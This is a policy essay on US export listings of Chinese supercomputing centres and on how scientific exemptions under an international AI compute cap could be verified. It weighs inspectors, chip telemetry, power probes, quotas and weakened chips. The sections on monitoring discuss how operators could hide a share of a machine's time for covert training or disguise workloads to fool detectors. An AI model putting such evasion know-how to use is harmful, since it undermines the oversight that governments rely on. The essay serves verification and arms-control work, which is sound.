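LineShine is also a capable machine for science. It leads the world on the HPCG benchmark, scoring about a quarter higher than El Capitan. It is weaker at low-precision calculations because it has no dedicated AI accelerators. On a benchmark that mixes low and high precision, it reaches 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. Reuters reported that US export controls probably put the tools for making advanced AI chips out of China's reach.

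Those limits on manufacturing are the main confounder in this debate. A listing prevents a centre from buying American goods, but it does not stop a Chinese factory from producing a better chip. Comparing supercomputer processors with Chinese phone or office chips from companies that BIS never listed could separate the two effects. If both are still made with the same old processes, limits on factory equipment are the likely cause. If the supercomputer chips are distinctly worse, the listings are more responsible.

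Goodrich draws a different lesson from LineShine. In an article reproduced by World Trade Scanner, he says that ordinary processors are a loophole and that Washington should control their export and their manufacture for China more strictly. The 2022 rule already restricts sales to supercomputer builders, so the gap he describes must lie mostly in manufacturing, where the manufacturer may not know or reveal what a general-purpose processor is for.

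The controls probably delayed Tianhe-2 by a year or more and may have set Sugon back further. They did not stop China from building machines that match the best American ones in double precision, the arithmetic most weapons simulation needs. China is still furthest behind in AI arithmetic, and the listings alone cannot explain that gap.

### What China stopped publishing

In November 2019 China had 228 of the world's 500 fastest computers on the TOP500, against 117 for the United States. By November 2025 China had 40, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Så bluffar USA om sina superdatorer* (2025), an opinionated article in a Swedish electronics magazine. Qazinform reported that a year later China had 18 and the United States had 163. The older Chinese machines dropped off the list as faster ones from other countries joined it.

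These figures overstate the loss of information about research centres, because many TOP500 entries are commercial clusters. The machine in 500th place in June 2016, for example, belonged to an unnamed Chinese internet company. American cloud companies also mostly keep their largest AI systems off the list. The absence of OceanLight and Tianhe-3 is stronger evidence of that loss, because a research centre would normally want to advertise a world record.

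Elektroniktidningen blames the listings for this silence. The timing partly supports that view. China kept submitting its best machines, including TaihuLight, after the first listings in 2015, and the count of 228 dates from five months after the Sugon listing. But OceanLight reportedly ran its test in March 2021, BIS listed the Wuxi centre in April, and the machine was missing from the next TOP500 in June. Tom's Hardware says China stopped submitting around 2021 and Reuters says 2023, perhaps because the record machines disappeared before the ordinary ones.

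Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to submit results, and that the purpose was to avoid American attention. This is hearsay, but Dongarra has unusually good contacts, and his account suggests that the decision was made above the level of individual centres.

China also became more secretive at home. The 2024 edition of its official ranking of its 100 fastest computers named the builder of one leading system only as "Server Provider" and described its chips in general terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. It listed no exascale machine. LineShine topped the 2026 edition with 4.5 times the speed of the 2025 leader, which implies that the 2025 leader ran at about 0.49 exaflops. The ranking therefore still left out OceanLight and Tianhe-3 in 2025.

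LineShine complicates the link between export listings and secrecy. The Shenzhen centre submitted a record result while under the same restrictions as the Wuxi centre. Its designers told Dongarra that they had used no government money and so felt free to submit. This is a curious claim for a machine at a national centre, and nobody seems to have published its accounts. If it is true, Chinese rules on state projects may do more than fear of export listings to keep centres from submitting results. The identity of the chip's maker, the fact most useful to American export officials, remained secret.

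The listings probably explain much, but not all, of China's silence about record machines after 2021. Secrecy about suppliers began earlier, when NUDT refused to reveal how it made the Matrix-2000, and has continued since China returned to the TOP500. LineShine was the only big system China reported in November 2026, according to TOP500 (2026).

### Cooperation with listed centres

In September 2016 Dongarra told an American audience where to apply online for time on TaihuLight. A simulation of materials run on the machine was a finalist for that year's Gordon Bell Prize. The team included the University of South Carolina and Columbia University, working with the Wuxi centre, TaihuLight's builder and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

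A listing does not forbid joint papers, since published research is outside the EAR. But a team shares unpublished code and technical data long before it publishes, and since April 2021 an American university has had to check whether sending these to the Wuxi centre requires a licence. Many university lawyers would presumably advise against the project. A count of joint papers before and after the listing would suggest how much work was lost, though the pandemic and worsening scientific relations between the two countries would also have affected the numbers.

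Some contact has survived. Dongarra inspected LineShine in Shenzhen and published details of its processors, memory and network. Lu Yutong collected the TOP500 award in Hamburg. For the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, scientists entered 14 projects that used LineShine, and six became finalists, three of them for the climate prize. The projects Dongarra describes include an Earth model, a search for new drugs and a study of the airflow around a complete aircraft. Because these projects were prize entries, they don't show how the machine is used day to day.

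### Secrecy as evidence

The listings also made secrecy weaker evidence of military ties, because they gave civilian centres a good reason to hide their machines too. Invented figures can illustrate the effect. Suppose that, without any listings, 10 per cent of civilian centres and 50 per cent of military ones would hide a record machine. Secrecy would then be five times as likely at a military centre. If the threat of American controls raised those shares to 60 and 90 per cent, secrecy would be only 1.5 times as likely at a military centre.

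A centre's public disclosures have also become harder to interpret. A centre can publish its speed, its processor design and a dozen civilian projects, as the Shenzhen centre did, without identifying its suppliers or most of its users. American officials would need the user records to find out whether such a centre does weapons work, but its managers have to expect that they would use anything they learned to cut off its suppliers.

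## Scientific exemptions under a cap and how they could be checked

Under a scientific exemption, inspectors would ask research centres for the kind of records that the listings gave the centres a reason to hide. Which records inspectors need depends on whether the other government fears that an exempted machine does weapons work or that somebody uses it to train AI beyond the cap. The American listings concern weapons work. BIS did not accuse any of the seven centres of exceeding an AI limit, since no such limit exists.

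### From weapons work to hidden AI training

Citing the listings as a reason to refuse a Chinese centre an exemption from an AI cap is therefore an argument by analogy, though one with some force. If the Tianjin files are genuine, a centre with thousands of civil clients also served weapons researchers, and it could serve an AI developer too. A missile simulation and an airliner simulation can leave identical job records, so a centre could easily mislabel work. China's record-breaking machines stayed off the public rankings for years. NUDT allegedly kept buying American goods under an alias, and Phytium's chips were found in a military computer despite the company's assurances.

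The analogy is also imperfect because NUDT got around an American rule that China never accepted, whereas a cap would be China's own promise. If the press account is right, Phytium did break a promise, but it was a company's promise to a supplier. Most importantly, missile and airliner simulations are the same type of calculation, but AI training is a different type, so hidden training leaves traces that hidden weapons work does not. The centres' record is a good reason to expect secrecy from them, but it is weak evidence of whether they would train AI in secret.

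China could make the same case against the United States, where Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer from open science to classified work and Livermore uses an unclassified computer for work on conventional weapons. China arguably has more reason to fear hidden training, since the United States leads in AI. Any check the United States wants at the Shenzhen supercomputing centre would have to be one it could accept at Los Alamos.

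### What a hidden tenth could train

Consider an illustrative research site with 20,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is about the speed of an Nvidia H100. Suppose that training uses 40 per cent of this speed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, put the share that AI developers commonly achieve at around 50 per cent. The site then performs

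20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second,

or about 7 × 10^23 a day. It reaches 10^26 in about 145 days. A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations until the government rescinded it in January 2025, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recount.

If the site uses nine-tenths of its computing capacity for legitimate science and hides its use of the rest, the hidden tenth yields 10^25 operations in the same 145 days. The operators could set aside 2,000 chips for the hidden work or use the whole machine for 2.4 hours every night.

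*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, at about 3 × 10^24 operations. Its draft US–China agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. The hidden tenth of the site's time would pass that limit in about two weeks, and even 1 per cent would reach it within the 145 days. The paper also estimates that the number of operations needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, so an exemption with fixed numerical limits would become looser over time.

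Existing supercomputers are already in this range. LineShine could perform 10^26 training operations in about 146 days and El Capitan in about 69, on the optimistic assumption that both sustain their mixed-precision benchmark speeds. LineShine has no separate AI accelerators, so a cap that counted only accelerators would not cover it.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site of 20,000 chips is therefore hard to hide, while a separate building with 2,000 might escape notice. Those 2,000 chips would be even harder to spot inside an exempted site, where large cooling equipment and a large electricity bill are expected.

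### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

The United States has tried to check the use of exported supercomputers before. In January 1996 it raised the speeds above which exporters needed a licence, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Companies could then sell computers of 2,000 to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to countries such as Russia and China without a licence if they judged the buyer to be civilian.

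Within a year, both of Russia's main nuclear weapons design laboratories had American computers. The Arms Control Association (1998) reported that an IBM subsidiary sold 16 computers in September 1996 and one more in November, for $2.1 million in total, with the help of two Russian companies. The computers went to Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had built their first atomic bomb. In mid-October, between the two sales, the Commerce Department rejected IBM's application for a licence to sell the laboratory a different model. Silicon Graphics supplied four machines to Chelyabinsk-70.

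According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*, the stated purpose of the sales that Commerce refused was environmental modelling and nuclear safety. That could have been partly true, since weapons laboratories do such work, but nobody could have checked it from an order form. The IBM model in the application ran at 780 MTOPS, but the laboratory could have raised that to 7,000 or more by adding processors.

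Chelyabinsk-70's weapons work was public. In 1995 the Commerce Department had published a guide to Russian military sites that gave the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons" and listed no civilian products, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*.

These sales became known through Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, who announced them at a press conference in January 1997, and not through inspectors. The Arms Control Association reported that the machines were for simulating nuclear explosions. A US judge later fined the IBM subsidiary $8.5 million, according to BIS's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998). The fine was four times the value of the sales, but the Arms Control Association wrote that Russia refused to return the first 16 computers and claimed not to know where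 the last one was.

A Chinese case from the same period is closer to a modern dispute over scientific exemptions. Silicon Graphics acknowledged selling the Chinese Academy of Sciences a computer about twice as powerful as the one it had sold to Russia, also without a licence. The Academy does a great deal of civil research, and the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer* says it also helps develop long-range missiles. The sale alone does not show whether the computer was used for civil research or missile work.

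### The visits that Congress required

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to tell the Commerce Department before selling a computer of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in any of 50 countries of concern. The department also had to visit every exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS in those countries.

The advance notices worked fairly well. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 of them in just over a year. Government agencies allowed 828 sales and required a licence application for 101, most often because they suspected the buyer of military or weapons-related work. In nine cases the buyer had already received a similar computer without a licence.

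The visits went much worse, above all in China.

| Country | Computers exported, November 1997 to November 1998 | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |
| **Total** | **390** | **104** |

Only one check was completed on China's 191 machines, partly because of Chinese reluctance and partly because of US paperwork rules. China refused visits on grounds of sovereignty until June 1998, which ruled out checks on 105 of them. It then agreed to allow visits under certain conditions, but another 82 machines did not meet those conditions because they had arrived without a Chinese end-user certificate. The United States did not require exporters to obtain that certificate until February 1999.

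Inspectors noted a computer's serial number and looked for upgrades. They asked who had remote access and judged whether the security seemed too strict for a commercial site. Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable, but another, unfinished check pointed to a distributor that had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

GAO's *Export Controls* concluded in 1998 that such visits had reduced value because they verified where a computer was but not how its owner used it. In testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000), GAO called them important for detecting and deterring physical diversion, but added that as traditionally conducted "they do not verify computer end use".

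A visit of this kind could catch an operator who moved an exempted machine to a weapons laboratory, but not one who diverted a tenth of the machine's time, because the machine would still be at the declared address. Current controls on AI chips have the same gap. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they assume that officials can verify end use after the sale but give them no means of doing so.

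### Seven designs

Recent proposals for AI agreements pay little attention to scientific computing. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement measures in eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors and five include limits on chip-to-chip communication, but the comparison has no category for research machines. Most of what follows about simulation is therefore inferred from work on AI.

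| Design | Effect on hidden AI training | Effect on weapons work | What outsiders learn about secret work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Strong limit | Small | Whatever the cap's own monitoring shows |
| Quota | Limits the total | Small | Number and location of chips |
| Chips weak in AI arithmetic | Slows it about 15-fold | None | The chip's design |
| Slow networks | Slows it, but less as methods improve | Slows large simulations | The machine's wiring |
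| Inspectors at declared sites | Strong with continuous access | Strong only if they see input files | Potentially everything |
| Logs, chip reports and power probes | Good chance of detection | None, unless logs are honest | Timing, power use and perhaps project names |
| Joint operation | Strong on that machine | Strong on that machine | Everything on that machine |

### No exemption, or a quota

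The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues has almost no exemption. It would require any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility, and it lists "every supercomputer" as an example. But it limits training rather than computing in general. A weather simulation does not adjust an AI model's parameters, so it would not count as training and could be any size as long as it ran in a monitored facility.

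The limits would apply to scientists who train AI models. The draft allows special permission for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and for others that the agreement's director-general considers safe. A large AI model of the climate or of atomic forces could presumably qualify.

This design deals well with hidden training, but governments may not accept it. The definition would cover El Capitan, the main US nuclear weapons computer, so the United States would have to give Chinese monitors access to it. The design also does little about weapons work, because smaller machines can run many weapons calculations.

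A quota would leave research machines unmonitored but limit their number. At 40 per cent use, one chip of the illustrative type performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year. A country could have no more than 79 exempt chips if their combined output had to stay below 10^24 operations a year, about 790 if the limit were 10^25, and about 7,900 if it were 10^26.

A machine that just meets the American definition of a supercomputer needs roughly 1,500 to 2,900 H100s. In a year of nothing but AI training, it would perform 2 to 4 × 10^25 operations. A quota large enough for serious simulation therefore can't enforce a strict cap without other checks.

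Exempt centres could also combine their small quotas. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses excluding data centres from monitoring based on the type and number of their chips, and warns that better distributed training methods may allow developers to combine small clusters for a large run. Ten exempt centres with 790 chips each could then do the work of one with 7,900, minus the efficiency lost in communication between them.

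### Weaker chips and slower networks

Chipmakers could build research chips that are fast in double precision and slow in the arithmetic that AI uses. Nvidia has weakened chips before, but in a way that made them less useful for science. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), it reduced the communication speed of the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, and also reduced the H800's double-precision speed.

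A scientific chip would need the opposite treatment, and there is a limit to how far that can go. A chip can always store a 16-bit number in 64 bits and use its double-precision hardware, so it can train AI at least as fast as it can simulate physics. If 20,000 chips matched the H100's 67 teraflops in double precision and had no faster mode, they would perform

20,000 × 6.7 × 10^13 × 0.4 ≈ 5.4 × 10^17 operations per second,

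about a fifteenth of the original figure. They would need almost six years to reach 10^26, but only about three weeks to reach 10^24. Their owners could still simulate warheads at full speed, so this design does nothing about weapons work.

Many scientists would also object to chips that are bad at AI, because research clusters increasingly combine simulation with machine learning, for instance in studies of molecules and proteins, as *Minos* (2026) describes.

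A more flexible chip could run at full speed for permitted work and slow down for anything else. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated a chip that restricts parts of its own memory system, mainly the cache, a small store of data close to the processor cores. Cutting one resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. But they did not build the chip, and they tested only running language models, not training them.

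It is doubtful that the method would spare scientific programs. Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues found in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) that 81 per cent of jobs on Perlmutter, an American research supercomputer, were limited by memory rather than arithmetic. Restricting the memory system could slow these jobs as much as it slows AI. Ma and Forzani also assume that nobody can alter the chip, which is questionable if the government under suspicion controls the factory.

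Limits on networking have a similar problem. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if the connections between their servers exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if the chips are in one place or work together. Suppose a research machine could avoid monitoring by staying below that speed. In the earlier flow simulation, each half of the machine had to send the other about 2.6 gigabytes per time step. At 25 gigabits a second, this takes 0.8 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for the calculation. A 2.3-day run would take about 12 days, even if only the connection between the two halves were this slow.

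A limit on communication between chips would hurt drug screening much less than simulation, because each molecule can be a separate job. AI training lies somewhere in between, and developers are working to reduce the communication it needs. The limit could therefore hurt simulation more than the training it is meant to prevent. The technology is also immature, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists restricting this communication as an unsolved problem.

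A better use of the idea would be to limit the connection between an exempt site and the outside world. Scientists could keep a fast network inside the machine, and a developer would find it harder to combine several exempt sites for one training run. But this would not prevent training at a single site.

### Inspectors and repeated calculations

Inspectors who stay on site can do much more than the visitors of the 1990s. Scher and colleagues want American and Chinese inspectors to give written approval for every training run above 10^22 operations and to check that its code uses only permitted methods. The inspectors could examine code and training data but could not take any data away. Chip owners would update a register of their chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

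In the worst case, inspectors could have the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort because an operator can turn off all the chips in a facility from a single point. At a shared research centre, this would also stop weather forecasts and everyone else's simulations, so the threat is hard to use against a small violation.

Inspectors would need to open a job's input files to detect weapons work, because otherwise they can't tell a simulation of a missile from one of an airliner. But those files may reveal the shape of a stealth aircraft or the properties of a warhead material. A government with secrets on the machine will refuse, and other governments may refuse on principle, as China did until June 1998. Detecting hidden AI training requires less access, because an inspector has to establish only that a job is not training a model and does not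 need to know what it simulates.

Baker and colleagues discuss non-AI work in AI data centres in a short appendix. They suggest that the owner could run such work on ordinary processors. Alternatively, the two sides could classify a job from its code or its pattern of data movement, reveal it if it is not sensitive, or develop a way to verify it that resembles the partial repetition of training runs. An inspector would take two saved states of the calculation, restart from the earlier one on a trusted computer, and check whether the calculation reaches the later one.

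They do not work out this method for a simulation, but the earlier flow example gives an idea of how much hardware it would need. A thousand of its million time steps take 10^18 operations, which 125 H100s at 5 per cent efficiency would complete in about 80 minutes. The saved state is the larger burden because it takes up 10 to 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trusted computer would need 125 to 1,250 H100s just to hold the state.

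Rounding also makes checking harder, because two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, and in turbulent flow these differences grow. The inspector would so have to repeat short stretches of the calculation and allow for a small error. The trusted computer would also hold the complete input, so a weapons laboratory would need great confidence in its security.

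Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers as another source of evidence, since a large AI project typically involves hundreds of employees. A research centre also has system administrators who would notice 2,000 chips that never appear in the queue. Interviews need no new technology and don't require access to input files, but they work poorly where employees fear their own government more than they trust a foreign inspector.

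### Logs, chip reports and power probes

Job logs are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to falsify. Even accurate logs are rather vague, since a job name such as "turbulence" does not show what the job is for. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) sorts jobs on an academic AI cluster by keywords in their records and treats the resulting labels as suitable only for coarse grouping.

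Physical measurements are harder to fake. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips report every second, including power, temperature and memory use, without looking at the program or its data. Their classifier distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Only 65 of the 1,404 test runs were scientific computing, such as simulations of many bodies attracting each other, so the direct evidence about science is limited. None of the runs used more than eight chips.

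The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of non-training runs. Sunway TaihuLight handled about 3,000 jobs a day on average, so at the same error rate an inspector would get about 90 false alarms a day. Most could be dismissed quickly because they would come from small jobs. Genuine scientific training would also set off the alarm, so the exemption would need to limit the size of declared training rather than ban it.

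An owner who controls the software could send false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on tamper-proof reporting if the owner is the suspect. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on the chip's own reports by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. The probe took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They used these recordings to distinguish training, the use of trained models, and 25 kinds of non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy.

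The method works because training repeats a characteristic cycle in which the program runs data through the model, calculates how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. Memory speed appears to limit the update step, so the arithmetic units have less to do and power use changes noticeably. Simulations also run in cycles, but without this update. When Gargiulo and Kulp tried to disguise training, they detected most of the attempts, and the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. A disguise that halved the speed would cut the hidden tenth's output over 145 days to 5 × 10^24.

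The experiment used a single chip, and putting a probe on each of 20,000 chips would be expensive. Inspectors could instead move a smaller number of probes between chips at random. If they monitored 200 chips at a time, and 2,000 of the 20,000 were secretly used for training, each sample would include about 20 of those. To avoid detection, the operators would have to pause the training during every measurement, which would be difficult if inspectors measured continuously.

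Inspectors could also compare the site's total electricity use with its declared work, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The estimate must be accurate to well within 10 per cent to reveal a hidden tenth of the site's work, and to within 1 per cent to reveal 10^24 hidden operations over 145 days. This may be feasible for AI work, where specialists know how efficiently a program should run. It would probably be harder for simulations, which often use less than 5 per cent of a chip's arithmetic speed and differ widely in the energy they need per operation.

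None of these measurements can distinguish civil science from weapons work, because both can run the same solver. This limitation makes the measurements easier for a weapons laboratory to accept, but they still carry some risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies that used physical signals to reconstruct the structure of AI models, and a laboratory could reasonably worry that a detailed power trace would reveal something about a weapons code.

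### A jointly run machine

Two governments could also jointly build a research computer and control its job queue. Staff from each would be able to see every input file, and neither government would put secret work on the machine. This would be by far the best protection against weapons work and hidden training on that machine, but it would give no information about weapons scientists' own computers, which they would continue to use.

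Baker and colleagues propose something similar on a smaller scale, with "trusted clusters", physically secured by both sides, for analysing evidence of compliance rather than for research. A joint supercomputer would extend the idea but raise new problems, such as who pays, who sets priorities and whether a scientist from a listed university may use it. It would probably have to be outside China, because the United States applies a presumption of denial to applications to supply supercomputers there.

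### Which checks to combine

Several of the weaker designs become useful when combined, because their effects multiply. Suppose the 20,000 chips have no fast AI mode, and inspectors with power probes can reliably detect any diversion of more than a tenth of the site's time. The operators could then hide at most about 7 × 10^23 operations in 145 days, which is below the draft agreement's limit of 10^24. A quota of 5,000 such chips would reduce this to less than 2 × 10^23. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has tested the combination at a research centre.

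No similar combination exists for weapons work. Checking for it requires someone to look at the inputs or the results, and the countries that most want reassurance about each other's weapons laboratories are the least likely to allow that. An exemption under an AI cap should therefore require proof only that research machines are not training AI beyond the cap. If it also required proof that they do no weapons work, the United States and China would probably each have to exclude some of their most important machines.

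Negotiators would also have to decide what happens to information that inspectors learn incidentally. If an American inspector learned the name of a military client in Shenzhen, BIS could use it against the centre and its suppliers. China would have good reason to demand that inspectors not collect client names, or that the agreement forbid using them in export listings. Power probes have an advantage over job logs and interviews because they can show that a chip is training an AI model without identifying whose model it is.
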